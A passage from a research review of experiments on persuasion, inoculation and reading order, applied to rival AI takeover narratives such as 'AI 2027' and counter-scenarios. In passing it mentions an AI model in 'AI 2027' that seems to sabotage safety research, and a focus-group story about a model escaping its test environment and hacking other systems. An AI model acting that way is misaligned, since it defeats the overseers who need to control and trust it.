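| Message | Right after hearing it | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.26 |
| Arguments and inoculation | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.31 |
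| Arguments and story | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Arguments, inoculation and story | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.28 |

The story did as well as the inoculation, but neither did significantly better than the arguments alone. All of these differences are small compared with the fall in support between the two surveys, which was around one point in every group. Everyone who returned heard the attack, so the experiment can't separate resistance to it from persuasion that grew with time. Scully and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found that stories gave no such protection.

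Two details help explain why the story did better here than in the binge-drinking study. Listeners heard it together with a set of arguments. And because the mother described how marketing undermined her efforts, the story made listeners feel about as strongly as the inoculation did that companies were trying to manipulate them. A story can evidently create something like threat without refuting anything. The story did not reduce counterarguing, though that is how stories are supposed to work. Listeners who heard it argued with the message about as much as those who heard only arguments, and those who heard all three parts argued with it slightly more.

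Plain argument can also protect people against stories. The inoculations against the 9/11 conspiracy film, for example, gave people facts and logic. Compton and Mason suggest the possibility of warning people about how persuasive stories are in general. In a related 2023 study, Biddlestone and colleagues found that an inoculation told as a story indirectly reduced belief in conspiracy theories by making people less prone to the conjunction fallacy. This is the mistake of thinking that a detailed chain of events is more likely than one part of it.

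That lesson would be equally useful before reading *AI 2027* or its rivals. The "Optimistic" timeline depends on a trade war, an invasion and the destruction of a factory occurring in that order within two years.

### Personalised futures

The events in *AI 2027* happen to invented companies and officials. In October 2026, *The As-If Machine* by Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the story is about the reader. Participants told an AI system about their circumstances. The system wrote an opening scene set in their life, worked out how the event in the story might affect them and planned a plot. The participants then continued the story themselves for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

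In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the treatment group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 participants, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a story on the same issue written by experts. The other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

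| Measure and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes moved much less in the one on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity over the previous two years. Among people who knew little about science funding, attitudes did shift by 0.32 standard deviations against the experts' story, while among everyone else the shift was close to zero. The two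 experiments also asked different questions about attitudes, so settled opinion may not be the whole explanation.

Writing a personalised takeover story would probably make the danger feel closer to nearly anyone, but it would change policy views mainly among people who had none yet. The same tool might work for a counter-scenario, but both experiments used frightening futures, and Ashkinaze's team says that positive ones still need testing. A story in which AI only slightly improves someone's life may be harder to make absorbing for six minutes.

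The experiments also can't show whether personalised stories protect anyone, because no participant saw an opposing message afterwards and the researchers measured everything straight away. They don't compare stories with arguments either, because the experts' texts were stories too.

Some participants disputed the details even while writing their own story. The 14-month wait helped many of them imagine the problem, but others thought it absurdly long. One person found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A takeover narrative with exact dates and committee votes could prompt the same objections, because every precise detail gives a sceptic something specific to reject.

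### How much of the rival story to include

A writer who summarises a rival AI story before answering it can get the dose wrong in either direction.

The easier mistake is to give too weak a dose of the rival scenario. Suppose a columnist says that *AI 2027* is about computers that wake up and start hating people, and then explains why computers don't do that. A reader who trusts the columnist and later opens *AI 2027* will find a leaked memo about a model that seems to be sabotaging safety research. The columnist's rebuttal doesn't apply to this, and every argument in the story is new to the reader. The reader may also decide that the columnist never read the scenario, and stop listening to critics who did.

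An inoculation that presents the opposing view too strongly could persuade people of it. McGuire's 168-student experiment and the Dutch replication gave weak hints of this, even with brief objections. A full retelling of *AI 2027* would probably be riskier, because readers could get absorbed in it before they reached the reply.

Quoting helps with both problems. Buterin quotes fewer than 100 words from *AI 2027* on the killing of humanity, then writes several hundred about filters, sensors and immune systems. His readers see the actual claim but are unlikely to get absorbed in the story. But this may be too little exposure. Someone who later reads *AI 2027* from the beginning will reach the same passage after following several years of the plot, and may by then have accepted most of what leads up to it.

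None of the experiments above varied how much of a rival story people read first, but the Australian study suggests that adding more material doesn't always help. The version that combined arguments, inoculation and story lasted about six minutes, and it was the only one that made listeners argue with it significantly more than the plain arguments did. It also failed to preserve people's unfavourable beliefs about the industry after the attack, although the inoculation and the story had each done so separately.

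The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor contains both a strong dose and a weak one. Its long quotations are a strong dose, and some worried readers may find them more convincing than the answers. The weak dose is in its response to the sixth thesis, where the group had no date to quote for when AI might go beyond "normal technology". It openly guessed that its opponents meant something like 50 to 100 years, and argued that even a danger so far away deserves some preparation. Readers who take that answer to the original essay may find that Narayanan and Kapoor never committed to a date.

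## What happened when people read arguments about AI risk

Unlike the experiments described so far, about a dozen others have given people arguments about AI takeover, or come close, using essays, headlines, a public lecture and short statements about jobs. Most presented one side and measured whether it persuaded people, while a few presented both sides together. None tested inoculation, because none exposed people to an opposing message later.

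They still matter here because if takeover narratives barely change anyone's mind, a counter-scenario has little to protect readers from. Critics of *AI 2027* would likewise have little influence to counter among the people who read it first.

### Essays, headlines and articles

In 2016 Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to help him test five essays. He reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which essay they read. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation.

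Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays raised concern by about the same amount, and together they had a greater effect than the placebo. Readers became more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would defeat humanity (from 6.8 to 7.1), but their rating of whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3.

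A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. The inoculation text about the climate petition lost more than 60% of its effect over a similar period, so persuasion may last at least as long as the protection from inoculation. But the two experiments measured very different things, and about a third of Alexander's participants didn't take the second survey.

One reader objected that people could easily tell which essays were supposed to persuade them, and might have raised their answers to be polite. Alexander replied that some people given the placebo essay had written that they didn't understand what it had to do with AI. A bigger limitation is that all the participants already read his blog, and 60% knew the AI debate fairly well.

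*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that used shorter texts and far more people. They ran in the first half of 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a comparison group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content.

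The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be chance given the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, and they found no consistent sign that it does. This result is useful because critics of takeover narratives often complain of such distraction, although five headlines are a much smaller distraction than an hour with *AI 2027*.

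Tone seems to matter as well. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups read different articles explaining that future AI might lead to catastrophe. One article covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the risks raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the comparison group.

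All three articles increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but not by enough to rule out chance. It accepts that the danger is real and describes ways to deal with it, roughly as *AI 2040* does, so it isn't a counter-scenario. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses and therefore advises caution about the results.

In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned than before. Asking people whether a text changed their minds encourages them to say yes, especially if they can tell what the text was for. When researchers instead ask people to estimate the risk before and after reading, far fewer change their answers.

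### Arguments with counterarguments attached

The clearest example comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people about the future of AI. Its report *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument for worrying about AI, rated it and gave a new estimate.

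In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of doom, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, even though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 80 polls.

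AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments had affected the earlier results, so it removed them for the main round. In that round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Only about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, so this small rise is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

So the counterarguments seem to have turned a slight upward effect into a clear downward one. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because it rests on comparing separate polls of different people, one of which had only 40 participants. A better test would have shown the counterarguments to a random half of the participants in a single poll.

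Even if the explanation is right, this isn't inoculation. People read the argument and the counterarguments together, so their final estimates show only how they weighed the two. Nobody then gave them another message meant to change their minds again. The polls therefore don't show whether *AI 2027* would have had less effect on the 21 people whose estimates fell than on others, or would have brought their estimates straight back up.

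The counterarguments also came without replies, unlike the objections in McGuire's refutational defences. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether that would cancel the effect of merely seeing that objections exist. The replies would also make the page close to a refutational defence of the case for worrying about AI.

Asking people how compelling they find an argument about AI takeover is a poor way to measure whether it persuades them. AI Impacts included a fake argument in its polls, presenting the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

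The answer format also affected the results. People's estimates changed more, both up and down, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Their starting estimates were much lower when they chose between buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. If using a slider can shift estimates by itself, a change of one or two points after reading a story means very little without a comparison group.

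The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. As a reader pointed out, this was probably because the text gave 5% as an example of the substantial chance that experts assign to extinction, while participants started with an average estimate of 24% for extinction or disempowerment. Someone who starts at 24% and trusts the experts should lower their estimate. An argument meant to alarm people can therefore reassure those whose estimates were already higher than the figure in it. Similarly, a counter-scenario that concedes a 10% chance of takeover could worry a reader who had assumed 1%.

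### An evening at Harvard

People's views shifted more at a public event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took up the rest of the event.

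Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a public event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups them by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, and leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

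| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up, which is far too lopsided to be chance. But the arguments may not have caused the change. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an evening on another subject. Participants had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to be worried, and the second survey repeated the same questions, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

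Across the rows, people who already knew the subject moved less, and experts, if anything, moved the other way. Prior exposure could explain this in two ways. People who had heard the arguments before may have had less to learn from hearing them again, or people who had already met the arguments along with replies to them may have become resistant, as McGuire would have predicted. Only the second would be inoculation, and the survey had no questions about what people had read or which side it was on.

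People familiar with the subject arrived with estimates no higher, on average, than the newcomers', which suggests that earlier exposure hadn't already persuaded them. But everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A newcomer who does that is probably worried already, while an expert might come to argue. The starting averages could therefore match even if exposure does persuade people in general.

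The order of the questions may also have helped create the pattern, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might well have concluded that they had known little before, and someone who had learned nothing new might have felt like an expert. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten, which the paper treats as weak evidence.

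Alexander's experiment, which had a far larger sample and a placebo, only weakly supports the idea that people new to AI risk change their views more. The roughly 1,000 participants who had "a little familiarity" with the topic became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all participants, and he didn't think the difference meant much.

After about an hour, newcomers at Harvard had also become more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of real learning, but it could equally come from hearing one skilled speaker answer every objection.

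The event tested persuasion by a partly two-sided presentation. Kestin raised objections to the takeover view and Soares answered them, so the format was close to a refutational defence of that view. This might have made the audience harder for a critic to persuade, but no critic spoke to them afterwards.

In an earlier debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, both sides argued at full strength. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points to the sceptics. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and people voted later by email, so a swing that small may only reflect who replied. The result is therefore weak evidence that audiences move towards whoever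 gets to answer last without an opponent.

### People who work on AI or forecast it

*AI 2027* was written partly for people who build AI or make policy about it, and they have usually heard some of the arguments already. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested four readings on AI professionals and graduate students. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. The survey software gave each of them one reading at random:

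- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people want
- Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention existential risk and served as the baseline.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly, but none of the changes was significant. People responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the *WIRED* article. When asked what was implausible in the reading, one expert answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

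Field suggests that experts hold one of two robust worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. That may be true, and the experts' beliefs did cluster this way, but the readings were a weak test of persuasion and add little support for it. Only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people who quit at that point may also have been the ones who disliked the text most.

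Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would do some of the same things to reach them, such as keeping themselves running. Learning such ideas might make people worry, but worried people also go looking for them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship. At Harvard, people who knew more about AI risk started out no more worried than the others.

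In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 experts, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical, for eight weeks of reading and argument. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

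The median sceptic began by giving a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and ended at 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which is not something the sceptics had argued them into. (The institute counted only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a takeover that left billions of people living under AI rule would not have qualified. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those from Harvard.)

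The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. They searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. They agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

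Much of the remaining disagreement came from the groups' different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. It is not obvious how a story like *AI 2027* could change the sceptics' starting point, or how a counter-scenario could change that of the worried participants.

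This two-sided exchange was unusually thorough, but it had no comparison group either. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the result may have little bearing on readers with no firm opinion. But it rules out the idea that anyone who reads both sides carefully enough will reach the same conclusion.

### Dates, jobs and party politics

Some of the largest experiments on AI concern unemployment rather than takeover, but they help show how settled people's views of AI are and whether those views follow party lines.

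UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on whether AI forecasts alarm people more when the date is closer, a question that also applies to takeover narratives with a date in the title. In March 2024, in an experiment with 2,440 American adults, they told participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions. They randomly gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group got no forecast. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern but had no effect on support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

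Oddly, only the version with the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. This could easily be chance, since one of three versions can reach significance even when all three have nearly the same effect. If the difference is real, an early date makes a scenario less believable. Menon and Zhang conclude that beliefs about automation are hard to change, but a few sentences about what experts predict give people little reason to change their minds. Someone who ignores them might still respond to a detailed argument.

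*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a large test of rival AI futures. The experiment ran in October and November 2024 with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of them read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, and predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one. In the balanced version, the politician said that the future was uncertain and combined the two predictions. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The table shows how their later answers differed, in percentage points, from those of people who read no statement.

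| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The optimistic and pessimistic statements test persuasion, and the balanced one tests two-sided presentation. If good and bad news cancelled out evenly, the balanced statement's results would be halfway between the other two, at about +2.1 on one question and +4.6 on the other. They were slightly closer to the pessimistic statement's results on both questions, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

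Battiston and colleagues had also asked people for their opinions beforehand, and the statements mostly weakened those opinions. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. So people moved towards the side they disagreed with, the opposite of what happened to Leila's colleagues and her brother's friends in the invented example at the start. This pattern arises partly because someone who was already going to mention job losses can't be persuaded to start.

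The effects didn't differ significantly between left and right, and were similar in all three countries. Views about AI and jobs in late 2024 were evidently not yet part of people's political identity the way views about climate change are. But when people chose which petition they would sign, the statements pushed some groups further apart, including people over 65 and people who disliked technology.

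The statements shifted people's views at first, but when 2,991 participants answered again about two months later, the statements no longer made a detectable difference to what policies people wanted. The American presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, giving people other things to think about.

Research on campaign messages also suggests that concern about AI crosses party lines. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that tested messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. One story appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It started with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. Focus groups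 can show which messages people like, but not whether those messages change what people believe.

That order puts extinction last, which fits an earlier message test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk motivated them least to act, while jobs and children motivated them most. They also argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many people because humans are bad at imagining exponential growth, but this is a guess based on general psychology that they didn't test on readers of *AI 2027*. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they were measuring mobilisation, which can be low even among people who find takeover quite likely.

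All of these figures may be going out of date. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. When Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments on the general public in early 2024, some participants may have first encountered that idea in the experiment. A repeat of those experiments now would probably include fewer such people.

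### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read both a takeover narrative and a counter-scenario, in either order or side by side, so there is no direct evidence on whether one protects readers against the other. Testing this would require at least a second, opposing text and a measurement taken before people read it.

Several studies include one part of that design. Hoes and Gilardi randomised frightening and encouraging headlines, but each participant saw only one kind. Battiston and colleagues followed up with their participants later, but didn't give them the opposing statement. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants before and after a briefing packet, but it varied how human the packets made AI sound, and all of them were about risk.

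*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a very small pilot in which 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong made a set of forecasts. About half of them first read a frightening story about AI that asked them to imagine being the American president. In the story, their advisers told them that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, and recommended an immediate attack. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike.

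Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century. People who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four, including a 19% chance of a mutual pause in AI development, compared with 13% in the other group. With so few participants, this could well be a fluke (the combined test gave *p* = 0.04). The participants also didn't read an opposing story afterwards. If the result held up, a takeover narrative might make some readers more willing to believe a counter-scenario in which governments act in time, which inoculation theory would not predict.

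## Whether the order of reading matters

Any experiment on rival AI stories would need to test both reading orders, because the story someone reads first could affect their final view for at least four reasons.

Inoculation is one way the order of reading can matter, and unlike anchoring, it requires a refutation. In anchoring, people settle on an estimate after the first story, then adjust it too little when they read the second. Memory favors the second story, because the last thing people read is usually the freshest when someone asks for their opinion. Finally, a reader who is warned that *AI 2027* is about to mislead them may resent being told what to think, and trust the person who warned them less.

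| Reason | Counter-scenario first | Takeover narrative first | Strongest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | The narrative raises estimates less than usual | The counter-scenario lowers estimates less than usual | The first text refutes the second one's arguments |
| Anchoring | Final estimates stay lower | Final estimates stay higher | Readers had no estimate before |
| Memory of the last text | Final estimates end up higher | Final estimates end up lower | The texts are weeks apart and the question comes straight after the second |
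| Irritation | Final estimates end up higher | Final estimates end up lower | The first text warns readers about the second |

Inoculation and anchoring favour the first text, while memory and irritation favour the second. These effects could cancel out, so all four might be present even if an experiment found no effect of order. Final estimates alone can't distinguish inoculation from anchoring, but researchers can add or remove refutations, delays and warnings one at a time and see which changes the result.

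### First arguments and last arguments

In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell rearranged the transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they put all the material supporting the plaintiff in one block and all the material supporting the defendant in another. Some people read the plaintiff's block first, and others read the defendant's first. Miller and Campbell also varied the time between the two blocks and the time between the second one read and the verdict.

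| Time between the two sides | Time before the verdict | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first |
| One week | None | The last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

The third row is easy to explain, since people had a week to forget the first side and no time to forget the second. The second row is harder to explain, because Miller and Campbell tested how much people remembered, and memory didn't account for the first side's advantage. Something closer to anchoring may have caused it.

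People had no prior opinion about the vaporizer case, so they most resemble a reader who has never thought about AI takeover. If such a reader finishes both stories in one evening and discusses them a week later, the first story should influence them more. If they read the second story a week after the first and discuss it that night, the second should influence them more.

Political messages show a similar pattern. Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments in 2010, one on the Patriot Act (an American anti-terrorism law) and one on a plan to manage urban growth. Opposing messages roughly cancelled out when people read them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) explain that this happens because earlier arguments become harder to recall. But people who evaluated each message as they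 read it had more stable opinions and gave extra weight to what they had read first.

Someone who reads a counter-scenario in March and *AI 2027* in June will therefore probably be influenced mostly by *AI 2027*, and the reverse order should favour the counter-scenario. Someone who argued about the first story online the day they read it may be harder to persuade with the second.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that when people saw two sources in one sitting, the first had a clear advantage. Participants were 278 Americans who read Amazon product descriptions, followed by an AI-written summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. They rated each product after every step, and the first source anchored their judgment. The AI summaries had less influence when they came second, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position.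 Participants also said they found the reviews more helpful, so an anchor may hold only until people reach a source they prefer.

Committing to a rating after the first source may have helped anchor these participants, which would fit Chong and Druckman's exception. But the topics were dustbin bags and dog leads, which few people's worldviews depend on, so the result may not carry over to AI takeover.

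Wang and colleagues also found that negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones, and Burns, Pothos and White, in *Dwelling on the bad*, found that people give negative arguments extra weight. A takeover narrative is usually the more negative of the two AI stories. If people read it second and found it more persuasive, the reason might be its content rather than its position. A study that used only that order couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

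*Causal Persuasion* (2026) also offers a theoretical case for speaking first, based on a mathematical model of people who compete to explain the same facts. In one example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings, and the employer wants the employee to doubt it. MBA graduates do earn more, but in this example only because they have more ability and better social skills. If the employer speaks first, it can win by pointing to one other factor, such as luck in admissions. If the school speaks first, that no longer works, and the employer must bring up both ability and social skills.

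The school gains this advantage even though its explanation is wrong. The model describes how people would reason under certain assumptions, not how readers have actually behaved. But it suggests checking whether, after a good first story, the second needs a longer and more complicated argument to have the same effect, whichever is closer to the truth.

### Correcting a claim before or after people see it

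Van der Linden (2026) points out that people often keep relying on misinformation even after they acknowledge a correction. If so, supporters of prebunking have a good reason for wanting to reach people before the false claim does.

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested this directly with 2,683 people in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021). Participants read 18 true and 18 false headlines and rated their accuracy. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A comparison group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

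Tags shown after the headlines worked best, reducing mistakes a week later by 25.3%. Tags shown alongside the headlines reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. The early tags made people somewhat more confident in true headlines but had no significant effect on belief in false ones.

This result fits poorly with the usual argument for prebunking. If false claims survive because people refuse to revise their beliefs, the early tags should have worked best, since those readers had no belief to revise. Brashier and colleagues think people store both the claim and the correction, then forget the correction. A tag shown after someone has judged a claim works as feedback, which people remember better, especially when it surprises them.

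A one-word tag gives no reasons, though, so it isn't an inoculation. A counter-scenario that explains what is wrong with the takeover story gives readers more to remember, and might work better when read first than the tag did. If the explanation about feedback is right, it may also help readers to write down an estimate between the two stories, in whichever order they read them.

Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, compared fuller texts. They gave 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. Some participants first read a prebunk that explained common misleading techniques, and others read a correction afterwards. Both reduced agreement with the false claim. The correction did slightly better, and people who read it were about 3 percentage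 points less likely to want to share the article approvingly than those who read the prebunk. The two groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the article.

The corrections' small advantage may have nothing to do with timing, because they addressed the article's claim while the prebunks covered only techniques. Bruns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. Their results and the headline experiments still count against any general rule that earlier is better. McGuire's defences in 1961 also worked about as well after an attack as before it.

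Results from American and Brazilian elections look better for prebunking. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,772 Americans shortly before the 2022 US midterms. One group read a warning about false rumours, along with articles on how officials keep elections secure. Another read about Republican judges and officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020. A third read about unrelated subjects such as hiking. The share who said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner was 71.8% in this third group, 75.4% after the prebunking and 76.1% after the Republican statements.

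By December, the prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud, while the Republican statements no longer had a detectable effect. But none of the later effects differed measurably from the original ones, so there is little evidence that prebunking lasts longer than the statements. Among 2,949 participants in Brazil, prebunking did better than statements from allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, on four of six measures of confidence in elections.

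These experiments are weaker evidence about order than they seem. The two kinds of message had different content, and most Americans had heard the claims about the 2020 election long before, so even the prebunking did not reach them first. Carey and colleagues also chose, for ethical reasons, not to show anyone misinformation without a correction. Because participants never faced an attack message, the experiments measured whether the messages persuaded them, not whether the messages helped them resist later misinformation.

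A third experiment, in January 2023, tested whether the warning itself helped. Both prebunking groups read the facts about election security, but only one also read a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters. The facts alone significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while the facts with the warning significantly improved none. The two versions differed significantly on only one of the six measures, so this is limited evidence that the warning made the message less effective.

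The evidence that the warning did harm was clearer among Republicans. False statements about elections were believed by 41.3% of them in the comparison group, 19.7% after the facts alone, and 24.4% after the facts with the warning. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, says in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that in a polarised setting, people who hear that someone might mislead them can become more sceptical of the message that contains the warning. The European experiment is consistent with this, since 32% of people who read a prebunk thought it was trying to manipulate them, compared with 26% for the later correction.

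Yet a short warning about AI persuasion cut a chatbot's influence roughly in half in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. In those, a persuasive message followed the warning, so the warning had something to protect people from. In the election experiment no attack came, so readers could direct their new suspicion only at the facts they were reading. A critic who begins by warning worried readers about "doomers" might run into the same problem, as might a takeover narrative that begins by warning sceptics about industry propaganda. (A metainoculation uses this suspicion deliberately.)

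### How to measure resistance

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Each person reads two texts and then estimates the chance of an AI takeover by 2040. The neutral texts are stories about something unrelated. The average estimates are invented.

| First text | Then a neutral text | Then the takeover narrative | Effect of the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
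| Counter-scenario | 16% | 20% | +4 points |

As with Owen, the nurse, resistance is the difference between the two movements:

resistance = (28 − 20) − (20 − 16) = 4 percentage points.

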